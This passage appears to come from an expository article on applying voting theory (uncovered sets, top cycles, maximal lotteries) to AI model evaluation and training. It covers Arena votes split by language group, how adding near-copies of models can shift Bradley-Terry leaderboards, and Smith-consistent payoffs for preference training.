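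Simple counting did better on real rankings. Alqithami took twelve collections of rankings, three from elections and nine from sports, and tried to recover the uncovered set of each from a quarter of its records. The best method, which used no neural network, drew 512 sets of win probabilities that were plausible given the counts and recorded how often each alternative was uncovered. It had an F1 of 0.78 and found the exact set 32% of the time. A version of the smoothed rule applied to the same counts had an F1 of 0.65 and found the exact set 10% of the time. Selecting every alternative would have given an F1 of 0.52. The counting method was ahead on all four sources of the collections, but with so few sources the size of the gap is uncertain.

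On 36 collections of human rankings, counting again did slightly better than the trained system. But the uncovered set had a single member in 33 of them, so the result is only weak evidence about cycles.

Alqithami has not tested the method on verdicts from language-model judges, although AI agents originally motivated it. For now, anyone who wants to allow for uncertainty in the comparisons would do better to resample the counts and see which alternatives stay in the set.

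### Lotteries over models

Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2023 that evaluation should work like an election, with tasks or games as the voters and models as the candidates. The voting rules they considered included maximal lotteries, the probability mixes that no alternative beats on average. They also built a ranking from these lotteries by putting the models with positive probability in the lottery in the top tier, removing them, and repeating the process with the remaining models.

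Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues applied this ranking method to Werewolf to find out which pairs of models make good teammates. It sorted the 28 possible pairs into only six tiers, so many pairs shared a tier. They suggest that missing data may be part of the reason, since 368 of the 756 entries in the table of results were empty. But 336 of those entries are empty because two pairs that share a model can never meet under their rules, so more games would not fill them.

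Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, computed a maximal lottery from Arena's votes and got a much simpler answer, with all the weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This means that no other model in their data beat it in a majority of votes. As in the games, the pooled results had no cycle at the top.

Pooling the votes hid disagreement between groups of users, however. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the language groups of two randomly chosen users disagreed about which model was better 42–47% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues therefore look for the lottery with the best guaranteed win rate across all groups. With the votes divided into four language groups, that lottery was a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. It raised the win rate among the users the single winner served worst and lowered it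 modestly among the others.

One of their examples shows how sensitive pooled results can be to the mix of users. English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. Every preference is an 80–20 split.

| Share of votes from English speakers | Model 1 against model 3 | Top cycle and uncovered set | Maximal lottery |
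|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53–47 | model 1 | model 1 always |
| 45% | 47–53 | models 1, 2 and 3 | models 1 and 3 about 48% each, model 2 about 5% |

Each user's preferences are the same in both rows. More comparisons would not resolve the difference, because the sets and the lottery all depend on the mix of users. Anyone using them on pooled votes should also compute them for each large group of users.

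These lotteries use the size of each majority, unlike those that define a tournament's bipartisan set. They include only members of the top cycle, but some of those may be outside the uncovered set. If E beat B, B beat D and D beat A by wide margins, and every other game was nearly even, the lottery would include E, although A covers it.

### Copies on a leaderboard

AI developers often release several versions of the same model, so a good evaluation method should not let near-copies change the order of the other models. Bradley-Terry leaderboards allow this for the same reason as the Copeland score. With equal schedules, they rank contestants by total wins, so adding copies of an opponent that a contestant usually beats improves that contestant's position, as the copies of D did for B and C.

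The effect can be large on real data. In an experiment on 100,000 Arena votes between 55 models, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that ten extra copies of a well-chosen competitor could raise a model by up to 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. Adding a model that isn't a copy can also change the order. Gordienko and colleagues averaged each model's ranks on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model to a field of 15. In 44 of the 57 exam subjects, at least one choice of added model reversed the order of two of the original 15.

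Adding an exact copy of a model doesn't change which other models are in either set. But a leaderboard is more likely to contain weaker versions, such as a smaller and cheaper model from the same developer. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding a version that does no better than the original against any opponent never changes the maximal lottery's weights on the other models. Adding such a version can change which other models are in the top cycle or the uncovered set.

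Among the six contestants, E does no better than A against anyone, so it could be a cheaper version of A, yet C is in the uncovered set only when E is in the field. E's entry could also have changed the top cycle. If F had beaten E, F would have joined the top cycle through E's win over B, even though F lost to all four of the others. When a field has many versions of the same model, this is a good reason to prefer the lottery, or to keep only each developer's best model before computing either set.

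### Training on cyclic preferences

Developers also use pairwise comparisons to train models. Usually, people compare responses to the same prompt, a Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score, and developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The highest-scoring response may be outside the top cycle, because Bradley-Terry scores can rank an alternative with one lopsided win above a Condorcet winner, as in the earlier example of three players.

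An alternative is to train the model to play a game against a copy of itself, in which each tries to give the response people would prefer. The best strategy is a maximal lottery over responses, which picks only responses in the top cycle. Suppose instead that a player's lottery sometimes picked responses outside the top cycle. A rival could use the same lottery but redraw whenever it picked one of those. The rival would break even on average against the player's top-cycle responses and win on average against the rest, so the player's lottery would not be maximal. If the player's lottery never picked a top-cycle response, any response in the top cycle would beat it.

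In 2025, Zhekun Shi and colleagues studied this property under the name *Smith consistency* and worked out which payoffs in the game guarantee it. The argument above works if the response that the majority prefers always gains something and the other loses the same amount, as happens when the payoff is the win probability minus one half.

Training with other payoffs can go wrong. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, and all three beat a fourth response 51% of the time. Suppose also that the payoff is the logarithm of the win probability, which penalizes heavy losses severely.

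| What the player does | Worst average payoff |
|---|---|
| Picks among the three responses in the cycle, with equal probability | −1.03 |
| Always gives the fourth response | −0.71 |

A player who wants the best guaranteed payoff will always give the fourth response, although a majority prefers each of the other three to it. If the payoff were the win probability minus one half, the same player would pick among those three with equal probability.

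That payoff also avoids the top cycle's worst fault, which is that it can include a response even when everyone prefers another one to it. If everyone prefers response X to response Y, X does at least as well as Y against every other response and beats Y itself, so a maximal lottery never picks Y. The bipartisan set excludes covered alternatives for the same reason. These results hold for the exact solution of the game, which training can only approximate.
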